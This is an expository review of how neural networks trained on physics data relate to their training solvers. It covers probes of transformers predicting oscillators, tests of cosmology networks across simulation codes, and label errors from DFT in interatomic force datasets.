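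## A transformer trained on oscillators, examined from inside

The evidence so far has come from networks' predictions and from the equations they were trained to represent. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) instead examined the numbers that transformers compute on the way to predicting a harmonic oscillator's motion, and checked whether they match the quantities that a particular method would need.

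### Three candidate methods

Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers to predict a frictionless oscillator's next position and velocity from its earlier ones. They generated 5,000 training series of 65 steps from the exact sine and cosine solution. The starting state, the frequency ω and the time step Δt varied from series to series, with Δt anywhere between zero and a full period. The transformers had one to five layers and hidden states (the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next) of 2 to 32 numbers.

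The law is again s′ = As, where A now has the rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0). The study considered three ways of computing the next state, each of which requires a different matrix:

- Linear multistep methods need AΔt, which turns each earlier state into its rate of change times Δt.
- A Taylor expansion uses higher derivatives at the current state, and needs powers of AΔt. The study tested for the third power.
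- The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by exp(AΔt).

The first two are approximations that work well only for small Δt. The third is the exact flow map.

### Four criteria

Kantamneni and colleagues developed four criteria for deciding which matrix a network was using. They developed these on a simpler task, in which a transformer sees pairs (x, y) with y = wx and should need to work out w.

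1. A linear probe can recover the quantity from the hidden states. A probe is a regression fitted after training, and its score, R², is the share of the quantity's variance that it explains.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also predict better.
3. A regression in the opposite direction, from the quantity to a hidden state, explains most of the hidden state's variance.
4. Replacing the hidden state with the one that this reverse regression gives leaves the network able to predict, and changing the quantity first changes the prediction accordingly.

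The table shows the scores for the oscillator, with the undamped result before the slash and the result for a damped oscillator after it.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded (highest R²) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlated with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Explains hidden states (highest R²) | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
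| Intervention works (share of networks) | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the undamped transformers probably use the matrix exponential. They suspect the other two methods score well only because their matrices are related to exp(AΔt), which is a sum of powers of AΔt. To check this, they built artificial hidden states from exp(AΔt) alone. On the first and third criteria, the other two methods scored similarly on these states and in the real networks.

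The intervention score means only that 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing after the replacement, which is a low bar. But a failed intervention is only weak evidence against a method. In the y = wx task, a stricter intervention that tried to make every series behave as if w were 0.5 fully succeeded in only 4 of 25 networks.

The evidence mostly disappears under damping. The three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may have used a method they did not test for, or that less precise methods are good enough when the motion dies away. They also had to shorten the time steps to at most a thirteenth of a period, which makes approximate methods more accurate. Surprisingly, networks trained only on damped oscillators that swing before coming to rest could also predict heavily damped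 ones that never swing.

### Computing an exponential or reading off a matrix

The study is sometimes relevant to claims that networks imitate solvers. However, its data contained no truncation error, and multiplying by exp(AΔt) was the correct answer, so these networks had no solver artifact to learn.

It is also unclear whether the networks compute an exponential at all. Every series obeys sₙ₊₁ = Wsₙ for some matrix W, and two transitions are normally enough to determine its four entries. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, studied simplified transformers on such series, each with a different W. Their trained networks first estimated W from the earlier states and then applied it to predict the next state. An oscillator network that did this would pass a probe for exp(AΔt), because W equals exp(AΔt) in exact data. It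 would not need A, Δt or any method for solving differential equations. This would also explain the generalization to heavy damping, where the same procedure works with a different W.

### The same probes on Euler data

Suppose explicit Euler had generated the series. The step matrix would then be I + AΔt instead of exp(AΔt):

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1, Δt | −ω²Δt, 1 |
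| Exact | cos ωΔt, (sin ωΔt)/ω | −ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt |

Explicit Euler is the simplest linear multistep method, so the study's probe for it would look for AΔt, which differs from the full step matrix, I + AΔt, only by the constant I. A linear probe normally includes a constant term, so both matrices get the same score. The reverse regression also produces the same hidden states from either matrix, so all four criteria are tied. The probes therefore couldn't show whether a network represents the law's matrix A, scaled by the time step, and then applies Euler's rule, or represents only the full step matrix.

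A probe can tell Euler's matrix from the exact one only if ωΔt varies and is large enough. If every series had the same frequency and time step, both matrices would be constant and a probe would have nothing to measure. If ωΔt varies but stays small, sin ωΔt is nearly linear. For oscillators of a single frequency with steps spread evenly up to a thirteenth of a period, a linear function of Δt explains 99.98 per cent of the variance in sin ωΔt and 94 per cent in cos ωΔt. With steps up to a full period, the figures are 61 per cent and zero. This may partly explain why AΔt and exp(AΔt) scored almost the same in the damped experiments.

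Simply repeating the study with Euler data wouldn't work, because with a time step of half a period, Euler's method multiplies the amplitude by 3.3 at each step, or by about 10³³ over a series of 65 states.

The implicit midpoint rule keeps the amplitude constant, but a more basic problem remains because the transformer never receives ω or Δt. At each step, the rule turns the state through an angle of 2 arctan(ωΔt/2) instead of ωΔt. The resulting series is identical to exact data from the same spring with a shorter time step, so the network can't tell from the data that a solver was involved, and one that had learned the exact law could predict the series perfectly. A probe would still favour the midpoint matrix over exp(AΔt), because the researcher would calculate exp(AΔt) from the original Δt. The network would then appear to have learned the solver's rule even if it had learned the exact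 law.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run the following experiment, which would train the network to predict the next state from a single state, ω and Δt. Without earlier states, the network could not infer the step matrix from them and would have to compute it from ω and Δt.

Three groups of networks would train on the same inputs, one with targets from the exact solution, one with targets from explicit Euler and one with targets from the implicit midpoint rule. Because each example is a single step, Euler's growth is no longer a problem. The midpoint rule is a demanding comparison because, according to *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, it is the only one-step method that preserves both the amplitude and the direction of rotation. The table gives the correct outputs for ω = 1, starting at position 1 and velocity 0.

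| Rule | Next state at Δt = 0.1 | Next state at Δt = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.995, −0.100) | (−0.416, −0.909) |
| Explicit Euler | (1.000, −0.100) | (1.000, −2.000) |
| Implicit midpoint | (0.995, −0.100) | (0.000, −1.000) |

The larger steps are needed because the networks are not very precise. Two of the transformers that Kantamneni and colleagues examined had typical errors of about 0.02 and 0.06, several times the difference between Euler's method and the exact solution at Δt = 0.1. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also found that transformers have difficulty learning precise solutions to differential equations from examples in their input, and that adding layers beyond about four does not help.

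After training, the probes should test for the part of the exact matrix that AΔt cannot explain, such as the variation in cos ωΔt. A high score alone wouldn't show that the network uses the cosine, since a probe may be able to reconstruct it from several curved functions of Δt in a hidden layer. The same probe should therefore be run on the Euler-trained networks and on untrained ones.

The intervention would be more decisive. It would take a network trained on exact data and replace the hidden state for the exact matrix exponential with the one for Euler's matrix. At Δt = 2, the predicted position should move from −0.416 to 1. If exact-trained networks respond this way only to the exponential, and Euler-trained networks only to Euler's matrix, the method can identify a solver's rule inside a network. If both kinds respond equally to both matrices, the method can't distinguish them.

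An easier test would keep the original design but give each network only the first two states of a series. Two states are too few to determine an arbitrary W, so the network has to rely on the kind of matrix it saw in training. Suppose the states are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.997, −0.073). If they come from an exact oscillator, ω is 1, Δt is 1 and the next position is 0.48. If they come from an Euler solver, Δt is 0.50, ω is 1.71 and the next position is 0.96. Given three or more states, a network that estimates W from the series could continue either kind of data, so its predictions would no longer show which kind it was trained on.

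Neither test distinguishes a network that applies Euler steps to the true law from one that follows the modified equation exactly, which give the same outputs, as the first section explained. For the spring at a fixed step, the true law and the modified equation both give rates of change that are linear in the state, so a linear probe can recover either one from the inputs alone. A pendulum would be a better test because Euler's rule for a pendulum with angle x and velocity v needs only v and sin x, while the modified equation also contains a term proportional to v cos x. If the hidden states encoded this extra term and interventions on it changed the prediction, that would favour the modified equation.

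### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies compare possible computations inside networks trained on physical data, but none seems to have compared a solver's update rule with the exact one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) comes close, suggesting that a transformer might learn an inverse modified equation but leaving this to future work. According to the paper, a proper test would need the full state at a fixed sampling interval and a comparison with the inverse modified equation of a chosen solver. The comparison would need care, because an Euler step with an altered rate of change can reproduce any next-state rule, as it did for the spring. Transformer layers also normally add an update to their input, so finding an Euler-like step inside a network is not evidence that it learned Euler's method.

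Duthé and colleagues used an oscillator whose velocity was hidden, so the network had to predict the next position from the last two. The correct rule multiplies each of those positions by a coefficient and adds the results. A single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines earlier inputs, uses positive weights that add up to 1. The experiments showed that one head with an adjustable output factor could reproduce a lightly damped oscillator when both correct coefficients were negative, but not when they had opposite signs. Two heads could reproduce the second case.

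This two-position form would also separate Euler's rule from the exact one. For a frictionless oscillator the rules are

exact: xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(ωΔt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁

Euler: xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − (1 + ω²Δt²) xₙ₋₁.

Changing the time step changes only the first coefficient in exact data, where the second stays at −1, and only the second in Euler data, where the first stays at 2. Measuring the coefficients a network uses at several time steps could show which pattern they follow.

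Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately but had little tendency to generalize according to Newton's laws. The law of gravitation they recovered from it changed with the part of the data they used. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how that model divided positions into thousands of separate categories. They trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could use.

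With a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999 and the orbit's shape with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the probe recovered the shape better than the force, at about 0.998 and 0.9. The long-context networks also predicted more accurately. Fitting an ellipse works because every simulation contained one planet and a fixed sun, so it is closer to a regularity of the dataset than to the law of gravity. These results are correlational because Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions.

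Their data came from an accurate solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, so this experiment doesn't test for solver artifacts either. But a network that sees two positions could approximate the next one by continuing in a straight line and adding Δt² times the acceleration, which is the leapfrog method written in terms of positions. At their time step of 0.2, this would often be badly wrong. At the closest point of the tightest and most elongated orbit in their range, leapfrog adds a correction of 4 units towards the sun, while the exact correction is only 0.78. Liu and colleagues probed for the force at a single moment, which is the quantity leapfrog uses. Probing for the exact correction as well, and intervening on both, would show which one the network uses.

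## Cosmology networks tested on simulations from other codes

Galaxy formation, unlike an oscillator, has no exact solution to compare a network's predictions with. Cosmologists who train networks on simulations therefore often use cross-solver tests, which run the networks on the output of other simulation programs, called codes.

### Working backwards to the parameters

Most of these networks take a simulated map or catalogue and infer the parameters of the universe that produced it, rather than predicting motion. The two usual parameters are Ωm, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and σ₈, which measures how strongly that matter clumps.

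The people who run a simulation choose both values, so the training labels are exact, whereas in molecular chemistry the labels themselves come from approximate quantum calculations. The code's errors are in the maps and catalogues. A network makes errors if it relies on a feature that is related to Ωm in one code's output but not in another's, or not in the real sky.

Many of the simulations come from CAMELS, a simulation project for machine learning (Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues, *The CAMELS project*, 2020). The public data release (*The CAMELS project*, 2022) contained 4,233 simulations, about half of which modelled only gravity. The standard box is 25 Mpc/h wide, or about 120 million light years. Ωm varies from 0.1 to 0.5 between simulations, and σ₈ from 0.6 to 1.0.

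The usual score is the mean relative error, the gap between the true and inferred values divided by the true value and averaged over the test set. Because of these ranges, a constant guess has a much smaller error for σ₈ than for Ωm. If the true values are spread evenly, answering 0.8 every time gives an error of about 13 per cent for σ₈, while answering 0.3 every time gives about 44 per cent for Ωm.

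### Numerical method and modelling choice

Gravity codes follow particles of dark matter as they attract one another. They all solve the same equations but approximate the forces differently, so when their results disagree, the cause is numerical. Gadget computes distant forces on a mesh and nearby ones with a tree that groups particles, while Ramses and Enzo use adaptive meshes, which become finer where matter is dense.

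Hydrodynamic codes add gas, stars and black holes. Stars form on scales far too small for these simulations to resolve, so each code uses recipes for the effects of stars and black holes. The simulation suites IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid use different recipes. Their results differ largely because of these modelling choices, and a finer time step would not remove the differences.

Simulations differ widely in how strongly stars and black holes affect the distribution of matter. *The CAMELS project* (2023), which added the Astrid suite, reports that they reduce the clumping of matter at wavelengths of about 0.6 Mpc/h to less than 70 per cent of its gravity-only strength in SIMBA, but only to about 90 per cent in Astrid. By contrast, *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations* (Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) found that gravity codes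 agree to within a few per cent on all scales.

Testing a network across hydrodynamic suites usually changes both the numerical method and the recipes. Even parameters with the same name can control different things. For example, A_AGN2 sets the speed of black-hole jets in SIMBA but the amount of heating in Astrid. Testing across gravity codes changes only the numerical method.

### Halo catalogues from ten codes

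An early network in *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022) inferred Ωm to 12–13 per cent from the positions of about 1,000 galaxies, and to 4–8 per cent when also given properties such as stellar mass. It was less accurate on simulations that used other recipes. In *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos* (2022), Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues wanted to know how much numerical error alone could contribute to such failures. They replaced the galaxies with halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, and trained only on Gadget's gravity simulations.

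Shao and colleagues used graph neural networks, which treat each halo as a point and connect it to its neighbours. The inputs were distances and angles between halos, so moving or rotating the whole simulation box did not change the networks' predictions. They then tested the networks on simulations from five other gravity codes and four hydrodynamic codes.

| Inputs | Inferred | Error on Gadget | Codes to which the network transferred |
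|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Ωm | 10.1% | All |
| Positions and speeds | Ωm | 5.6% | All |
| Positions and masses | σ₈ | 5.9% | Gravity codes, for halos of at least 300 particles |
| Positions, speeds and two properties of the halo's core | Both | 2.7% for Ωm, 2.2% for σ₈ | None |

Only the network that was most accurate on Gadget failed to transfer to the other gravity codes, where it overestimated Ωm and underestimated σ₈. Its extra inputs were the halo's concentration and maximum circular velocity, which depend on the halo's dense centre, where the codes differ most.

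Shao and colleagues also withheld halo masses from the networks that inferred Ωm, because these masses can reveal Ωm through the way simulations represent matter. Each gravity simulation divides its matter into 256³ equal particles, so the mass of one particle is proportional to Ωm. If every catalogue lists halos down to 100 particles, the lightest halo has a mass of about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ Ωm, in the catalogues' solar-mass units (M☉/h). A network could then find Ωm by dividing the lightest halo's mass by 2.6 × 10¹⁰, a method that would be useless on real galaxies.

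Another problem was that Ramses and Enzo produce far fewer small halos than the other codes. Shao and colleagues made 20 catalogues from each simulation, each with a random minimum halo mass between 100 and 700 particles, so that the network could not rely on the number of halos. Networks trained on one catalogue per simulation did not transfer to other codes.

The σ₈ network failed on all the hydrodynamic codes, possibly because stars and black holes alter halo masses. Shao and colleagues suggest that the Ωm network may have learned a fundamental relation between Ωm and the positions and speeds of halos.

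### Maps from the same gravity codes

Bayer and colleagues also trained on Gadget simulations, but used a convolutional network and maps of all the matter in slabs 5 Mpc/h thick. The network worked well on simulations from three other gravity codes. On Ramses simulations, its error exceeded 20 per cent for both Ωm and σ₈, and always predicting 0.8 for σ₈ would have been more accurate. The halo network for Ωm had worked on Ramses, so whether a network transfers depends on its inputs as well as on the codes.

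The Ramses results were also at least as biased as those for IllustrisTNG, which includes gas, stars and black holes. A numerical difference of a few per cent in overall clumping therefore biased the results as much as a change in the physics did.

Bayer and colleagues traced the problem to resolution. Ramses refined its mesh only in cells containing more than eight particles' worth of mass, which left the emptier regions smooth. Gadget forms small clumps in those regions, some of which may not be physical, and a convolutional network is sensitive to such detail. The network gave biased answers even on Gadget maps when the simulation had twice the resolution used in training. Lowering the Ramses threshold to two particles removed the bias in Ωm, but the network then overestimated σ₈.

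Blurring the training and test maps over about six grid spacings, or 0.6 Mpc/h, did remove the bias for both Ramses and high-resolution Gadget in tests at a single cosmology, although the network's uncertainties grew. Discarding small scales has a clear physical justification, since the simulations don't resolve them.

Blurring is less certain to remove differences between recipes. A Gaussian blur of this width erases nearly all the structure at wavelengths of 0.6 Mpc/h but leaves about 70 per cent of the power at 6 Mpc/h, where SIMBA's jets still have a mild effect. After blurring, Bayer and colleagues tested the network's inferences only on gravity simulations.

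### Other recipes for stars and black holes

The recipes also change how strongly clumping responds to the parameters. According to *The CAMELS project* (2023), raising Ωm or σ₈ increases small-scale clumping less in Astrid than in IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. A network trained on IllustrisTNG to infer σ₈ from this clumping could therefore misestimate it on Astrid even if it worked on SIMBA.

*Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) estimates cosmological parameters from the absorption pattern that hydrogen between galaxies leaves in light from distant sources. Networks trained and tested on IllustrisTNG reached a precision of about 8 per cent for Ωm and 6 per cent for σ₈, but they performed significantly worse on SIMBA, which uses different galaxy-formation recipes.

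Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, applied a graph network trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies to simulations with a new set of recipes, without further training. The network failed to recover either parameter, and its stated uncertainties were too small, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from simulations with more galaxies than any in the training set. Within the training range, the error in Ωm was only 1.5 times the error on IllustrisTNG. A cross-solver test can therefore fail largely because the other code produces states outside the training data. Measuring the error within the shared range, as Nagamine and colleagues did, helps separate this effect from dependence on the code itself.

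Overlap between training and test data can also inflate scores. Galaxies in the same simulation box share the same large-scale matter field, so they are not independent test samples. *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification* (2026), which tests networks across IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid, therefore holds out complete simulations.

### Training networks to transfer

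Another approach is to train a network on several codes and penalise it for using features that identify them. Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*, did this with maps of neutral hydrogen from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. One part of their network inferred the parameters, and another, a classifier, used the same internal representation to predict which suite each map came from. Training adjusted that representation to make the suite harder to predict. The classifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

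They then tested the network on Astrid and EAGLE, which it had not seen. In the network they selected as best, the penalty reduced the errors by between 11 and 47 per cent. Averages over many training runs were less impressive:

| Parameter | Test suite | Error without penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Astrid | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Ωm | EAGLE | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| σ₈ | Astrid | 14.5% | 12.8% |
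| σ₈ | EAGLE | 12.7% | 11.8% |

With the penalty, the σ₈ errors are close to the 13 per cent that comes from always answering 0.8. The penalty greatly reduced the average bias in σ₈, but answers near the middle of the range would do that too. It also raised the selected network's σ₈ error on familiar data, IllustrisTNG, from 4.2 to 7.4 per cent.

Jo and colleagues define robust features as those that all the simulations share, and they state the assumption that every simulation is physically sound to some degree. Training of this kind can remove what distinguishes IllustrisTNG from SIMBA. It can't remove an error that both contain, because that error does not help the classifier. (Foundation models trained on data from many solvers face the same limit.)

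Domain adaptation goes further by using examples from the target data, often without labels, to align them with the training data. *HaloFlow II* (2026) reports that this substantially improved estimates of halo mass across simulations. The eventual target is the real sky, and *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (Ntampaka 2025) notes that networks trained on simulations often do much worse there. But alignment alone does not ensure correct answers. If the target maps are clumpier because their σ₈ is higher, forcing them to resemble the training maps could erase the difference the network should measure.

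One can also make the training suite more varied. *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026) varies 35 parameters of the IllustrisTNG model in boxes twice as wide. A network trained on this suite learns to handle different settings of one set of recipes, but not necessarily different recipes. The network that failed Nagamine and colleagues' test had trained on this suite.

A statistical check might show when not to trust a network that can't be made to transfer. Bayer and colleagues used PQMass, a test that divides the space of possible maps into regions and compares how many maps from each code fall into each region. With 50 regions, two matching sets of maps should score about 49 on average. Ramses and IllustrisTNG scored about 77 against Gadget, and the network's answers were worst on these two. But the three codes on which the network worked well also scored about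 64, clearly above 49.

An outlier test can therefore flag simulations even when the inference is accurate. After blurring, all the codes passed, including IllustrisTNG. However, with only 50 simulations from each code, PQMass could still miss small differences, and it doesn't measure the error in the inferred parameters.

### What a cross-solver test can establish

If a network fails on simulations from another code, its answers depend on the code or its settings, but the failure does not establish which code is closer to reality, or whether the network relied on a numerical artifact, a modelling choice or a limited range of training examples. For example, the small clumps in Gadget's empty regions may be an error in the training data rather than in Ramses.

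Success is harder to interpret, because the codes may share the feature the network relies on. The spring from the earlier sections is a simple example. Suppose a network learns to infer a spring's true frequency from explicit Euler data with a step of 0.1. In these data, a spring of frequency 1 oscillates at 0.9967, and implicit Euler gives the same value. A network that uses only the observed frequency would make no error on implicit Euler data, but would overestimate the frequency of a real spring of frequency 1 by 0.3 per cent.

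The particle-mass shortcut would have been much harder to detect. All the gravity simulations in the main tests by Shao and colleagues used the same number of particles, so the minimum halo mass was proportional to Ωm, as it was in the hydrodynamic simulations. When they tested simulations with eight times as many particles, they also required eight times as many particles per halo, which kept the minimum mass the same. A network that inferred Ωm from the lightest halo could have passed all these tests. Shao and colleagues excluded the shortcut because they knew how the simulations worked, and a cross-solver test would probably not have revealed it.

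They also found that the network depended on the program used to identify halos, which was Rockstar in all their main catalogues. The network, trained on Gadget simulations, had transferred across ten codes, but its error in Ωm rose to about 15 per cent when they used a different program, SUBFIND, on Gadget's own simulations.

The codes are also only partly independent of one another. SIMBA and Astrid both use codes descended from Gadget-3, which Shao and colleagues used for training, and CAMELS-CROCODILE uses a code built on Gadget-3's successor, Gadget-4. Nagamine and colleagues point out that the recipes in IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid have a similar structure, and that their developers tuned them to similar observations of nearby galaxies. CAMELS-CROCODILE instead bases its supernova recipe on detailed simulations of the hot bubbles that supernovae create.

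A successful test is therefore more informative when the codes differ in ancestry, recipes and calibration, and when researchers vary the resolution and the halo finder. Even then, the test could miss a small bias between codes. If a network's error is about 6 per cent per box, the average over 50 independent boxes still has an uncertainty of nearly 1 per cent, which could hide a smaller bias.

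## Molecular force models trained on imperfect quantum calculations

Unlike the cosmology networks, networks that predict the forces between atoms train on exact inputs and inexact labels. The atoms' positions are exact because someone chose them, but the forces come from approximate quantum calculations.

### From electrons to forces

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are networks used to simulate how molecules and materials move. An ordinary solver moves the atoms in small time steps, and the network supplies the forces at each step. Quantum mechanics determines the true forces, but solving its equations exactly for many electrons takes too much computation. Most training data therefore come from density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energy from the density of electrons.

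A DFT program starts with a guess at this density and improves it repeatedly until the energy changes by less than a set tolerance. The force on each atom is minus the slope of the final energy with respect to that atom's position. Errors can enter in several ways:

- The functional, a formula for the part of the energy that has no known exact expression, is an approximation.
- The basis set, the functions from which the program builds the electrons' states, is finite.
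- The program replaces some integrals with sums over a grid of points.
- The repeated improvement can stop too early.
- Shortcuts such as RIJCOSX, which speeds up the most expensive integrals, add their own errors.

The functional is a modelling choice, like leaving air resistance out of a pendulum simulation. Finer grids and tighter tolerances bring the computed force closer to the one the functional implies, which may still differ from the force in nature. Below, the "true" force means the well-converged result for the chosen functional, and the label error is the difference between a training label and that result.

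### A sum that must be zero

Moving a whole molecule through empty space by a displacement a doesn't change its energy:

E(r₁ + a, …, r_N + a) = E(r₁, …, r_N).

Differentiating with respect to a shows that the slopes of E for all the atoms add up to zero. The forces are minus these slopes, so

F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N = 0.

The forces on a molecule's atoms add up to zero when there is no external field, both in real molecules and for every functional. If the sum, called the net force, is not zero in a dataset, it is a numerical error. Anyone can find this error by adding the forces, without a more accurate calculation.

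A bug report on the SPICE dataset, *Large gradient errors in some clusters* (2024), by the user njzjz, lists forces for a potassium ion and a chloride ion at several distances. At one distance, the force is 183 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) on one ion and 176 meV/Å in the opposite direction on the other. Typical forces in simulations are hundreds or thousands of meV/Å. The two forces should cancel, but they leave a net force of about 8 meV/Å, or 4 per cent of the force on either ion. It isn't clear from this discrepancy alone which force is wrong, or whether both are.

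Checking the net force also does not detect errors that cancel. If the equal and opposite forces on two atoms were both 20 meV/Å too strong, they would still add up to zero. The net force therefore sets only a minimum for the label error. For example, a net force of 1 meV/Å per atom implies a root-mean-square error of at least 0.58 meV/Å in the force components, with the minimum reached when the error is spread evenly over the atoms.

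### Label errors in published datasets

Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, applied the check to seven molecular datasets. For four of the datasets, they also recalculated the forces on 1,000 random structures, using the same functional and basis set but more accurate numerical settings.

| Dataset | Structures | Net force below 1 meV/Å per atom | Root-mean-square label error |
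|---|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x (larger basis set) | 4.6 million | 0.1% | 33.2 meV/Å |
| Transition1x | 9.6 million | 60.8% | 26.9 meV/Å |
| AIMNet2 | 20.1 million | 42.8% | 4.8 meV/Å |
| SPICE | 2.0 million | 98.6% | 1.7 meV/Å |

Errors were widespread in the ANI-1x labels computed with a larger basis set, although these were meant to be more accurate than the smaller-basis labels. In Transition1x, a few outliers caused most of the error, which falls to 4.0 meV/Å without them. SPICE also had rare errors of up to tens of thousands of meV/Å, often in molecules containing bromine or iodine. Net forces were negligible in nearly all of ANI-1xbb, QCML and the smaller-basis part of ANI-1x, and zero to within numerical precision in OMol25.

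Kuryla and colleagues traced the net forces in ANI-1x, Transition1x and AIMNet2 to RIJCOSX in older versions of the ORCA program. Version 6 no longer produces them, but using RIJCOSX still changes individual forces by up to several meV/Å. A dataset can therefore pass the net-force check and still contain errors of this size.

SPICE came from a different program, Psi4, and denser grids nearly eliminated its net forces. However, the improved Psi4 forces still differed from the ORCA reference by 1.5 meV/Å, so most of the 1.7 meV/Å in the table may come from differences between the two programs.

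Materials datasets have similar problems. In one part of OMat24, 65 per cent of the structures had net forces above 1 meV/Å per atom because the program had stopped too early. For one crystal, a tighter tolerance reduced the net force from 14.9 to 0.2 meV/Å.

Kuryla and colleagues put the errors of general-purpose force models at tens of meV/Å, and sometimes as low as 10. They recommend keeping label errors to 1 meV/Å or less. The label error in the ANI-1x dataset is more than three times the prediction error of the best models.

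### Noise, systematic error and symmetry

The harm from a label error depends on the kind of error and the model's architecture. Many models output a single energy that depends only on the atoms' relative positions, and compute the forces from its slopes. As explained above, these forces always add up to zero, so such models can't reproduce a net force in the labels, while models that output forces directly can.

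Suppose two atoms are joined by a stretched bond, with true forces of +1000 and −1000 meV/Å, and each model trains on 100 labelled copies of this structure. An energy model must fit equal and opposite forces to the two atoms, while a direct model can fit a separate force to each.

First, suppose each label has an independent random error of about 30 meV/Å. The direct model averages 100 labels for each atom, which leaves a typical error of 30/√100, or 3 meV/Å. The energy model fits its one number to all 200 labels, which leaves a typical error of 30/√200, or about 2 meV/Å.

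If the error is instead systematic and adds +20 meV/Å to the force on each atom, every copy has the labels +1020 and −980. The direct model learns these values exactly. The energy model's best fit is +1000 and −1000, the true forces. But if the error makes the pull between the atoms 20 meV/Å too strong, the labels are +1020 and −1020, and both models learn the wrong force no matter how many copies they are trained on.

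The table shows how each model would score on new labels with the same kind of error.

| Label error | Model | Error against labels | Error against true forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, about 30 | Energy | 30 | 2 |
| Independent, about 30 | Direct | 30 | 3 |
| Same push of 20 on both atoms | Energy | 20 | 0 |
| Same push of 20 on both atoms | Direct | 0 | 20 |
| Pull too strong by 20 | Energy | 0 | 20 |
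| Pull too strong by 20 | Direct | 0 | 20 |

Requiring the forces to sum to zero removes 1/N of the squared error when the errors on N atoms are independent, which is half for two atoms but only 2 per cent for 50. A two-atom example therefore makes the symmetry look more effective than it usually is. Energy models also have to derive the forces for every structure from one energy function, which rules out further errors, but they can still learn a smooth error in the energy itself.

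Direct models can have the same filter. *Orb* (2024) describes a direct model that subtracts the average force from its predictions and, for isolated molecules, also removes any net torque. Without these corrections, simulations could become very unstable.

Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces*, trained both kinds of model on OC25, a dataset of solid surfaces in contact with liquids. Against accurately converged test forces, an energy model had a mean error of 15 meV/Å, and a direct model of the same size had a mean error of 20 meV/Å. A direct model eight times larger reached 9 meV/Å, so the symmetry mattered less than size in this comparison.

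### Do cleaner labels give better models?

A DFT program normally makes the same error each time it runs on the same structure, so label errors aren't strictly random. They can still average out if they vary erratically between similar structures, because a smooth model can't fit such variation.

Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested this on 20,000 arrangements of beryllium atoms. They calculated every arrangement at six levels of numerical precision, with the same functional throughout. The coarsest calculation took about 8 seconds per arrangement and the finest about 1,000. They trained an energy model on half the arrangements at each level and tested it on the other half. The table gives root-mean-square force errors in meV/Å for models trained with extra weight on the forces.

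| Training labels | Label error | Model against its own kind of label | Model against the finest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (coarsest) | 418 | 379 | 243 |
| Level 2 | 163 | 191 | 117 |
| Level 3 | 78 | 132 | 109 |
| Level 4 | 51 | 118 | 107 |
| Level 5 | 10 | 107 | 107 |
| Level 6 (finest) | 0 | 107 | 107 |

At levels 1 and 2, the models were more accurate than the labels they were trained on, just as some emulators were more accurate than their training solvers. Cleaner labels improved the models substantially up to level 3 but hardly at all after that, because this type of model has an error of about 107 even with the finest labels. A more flexible model would keep improving with cleaner labels beyond level 3. Baghishov and colleagues found that their simplest models performed about equally well with labels from levels 3, 4 and 5, while their most complex models were more sensitive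 to the level used. They suggest roughly matching the precision of the labels to the accuracy the model can reach.

The errors in the force labels were spread symmetrically around zero, but the errors in the energy labels were partly systematic and depended on the shape of the simulated cell. At level 2, giving the energies less weight in training reduced the model's energy error from 32 to 26 meV per atom, after correction for a constant offset. The model then relied more on the forces, whose errors averaged out.

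Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, replaced DFT with simple formulas for the forces, so they knew the exact law. They added independent noise to the training labels and tested on noiseless data. The noise had little effect on accuracy until it exceeded the model's error without noise. MACE, a large graph network, was the least affected of the three model types tested. The experiment didn't include systematic errors, so these results don't extend to them.

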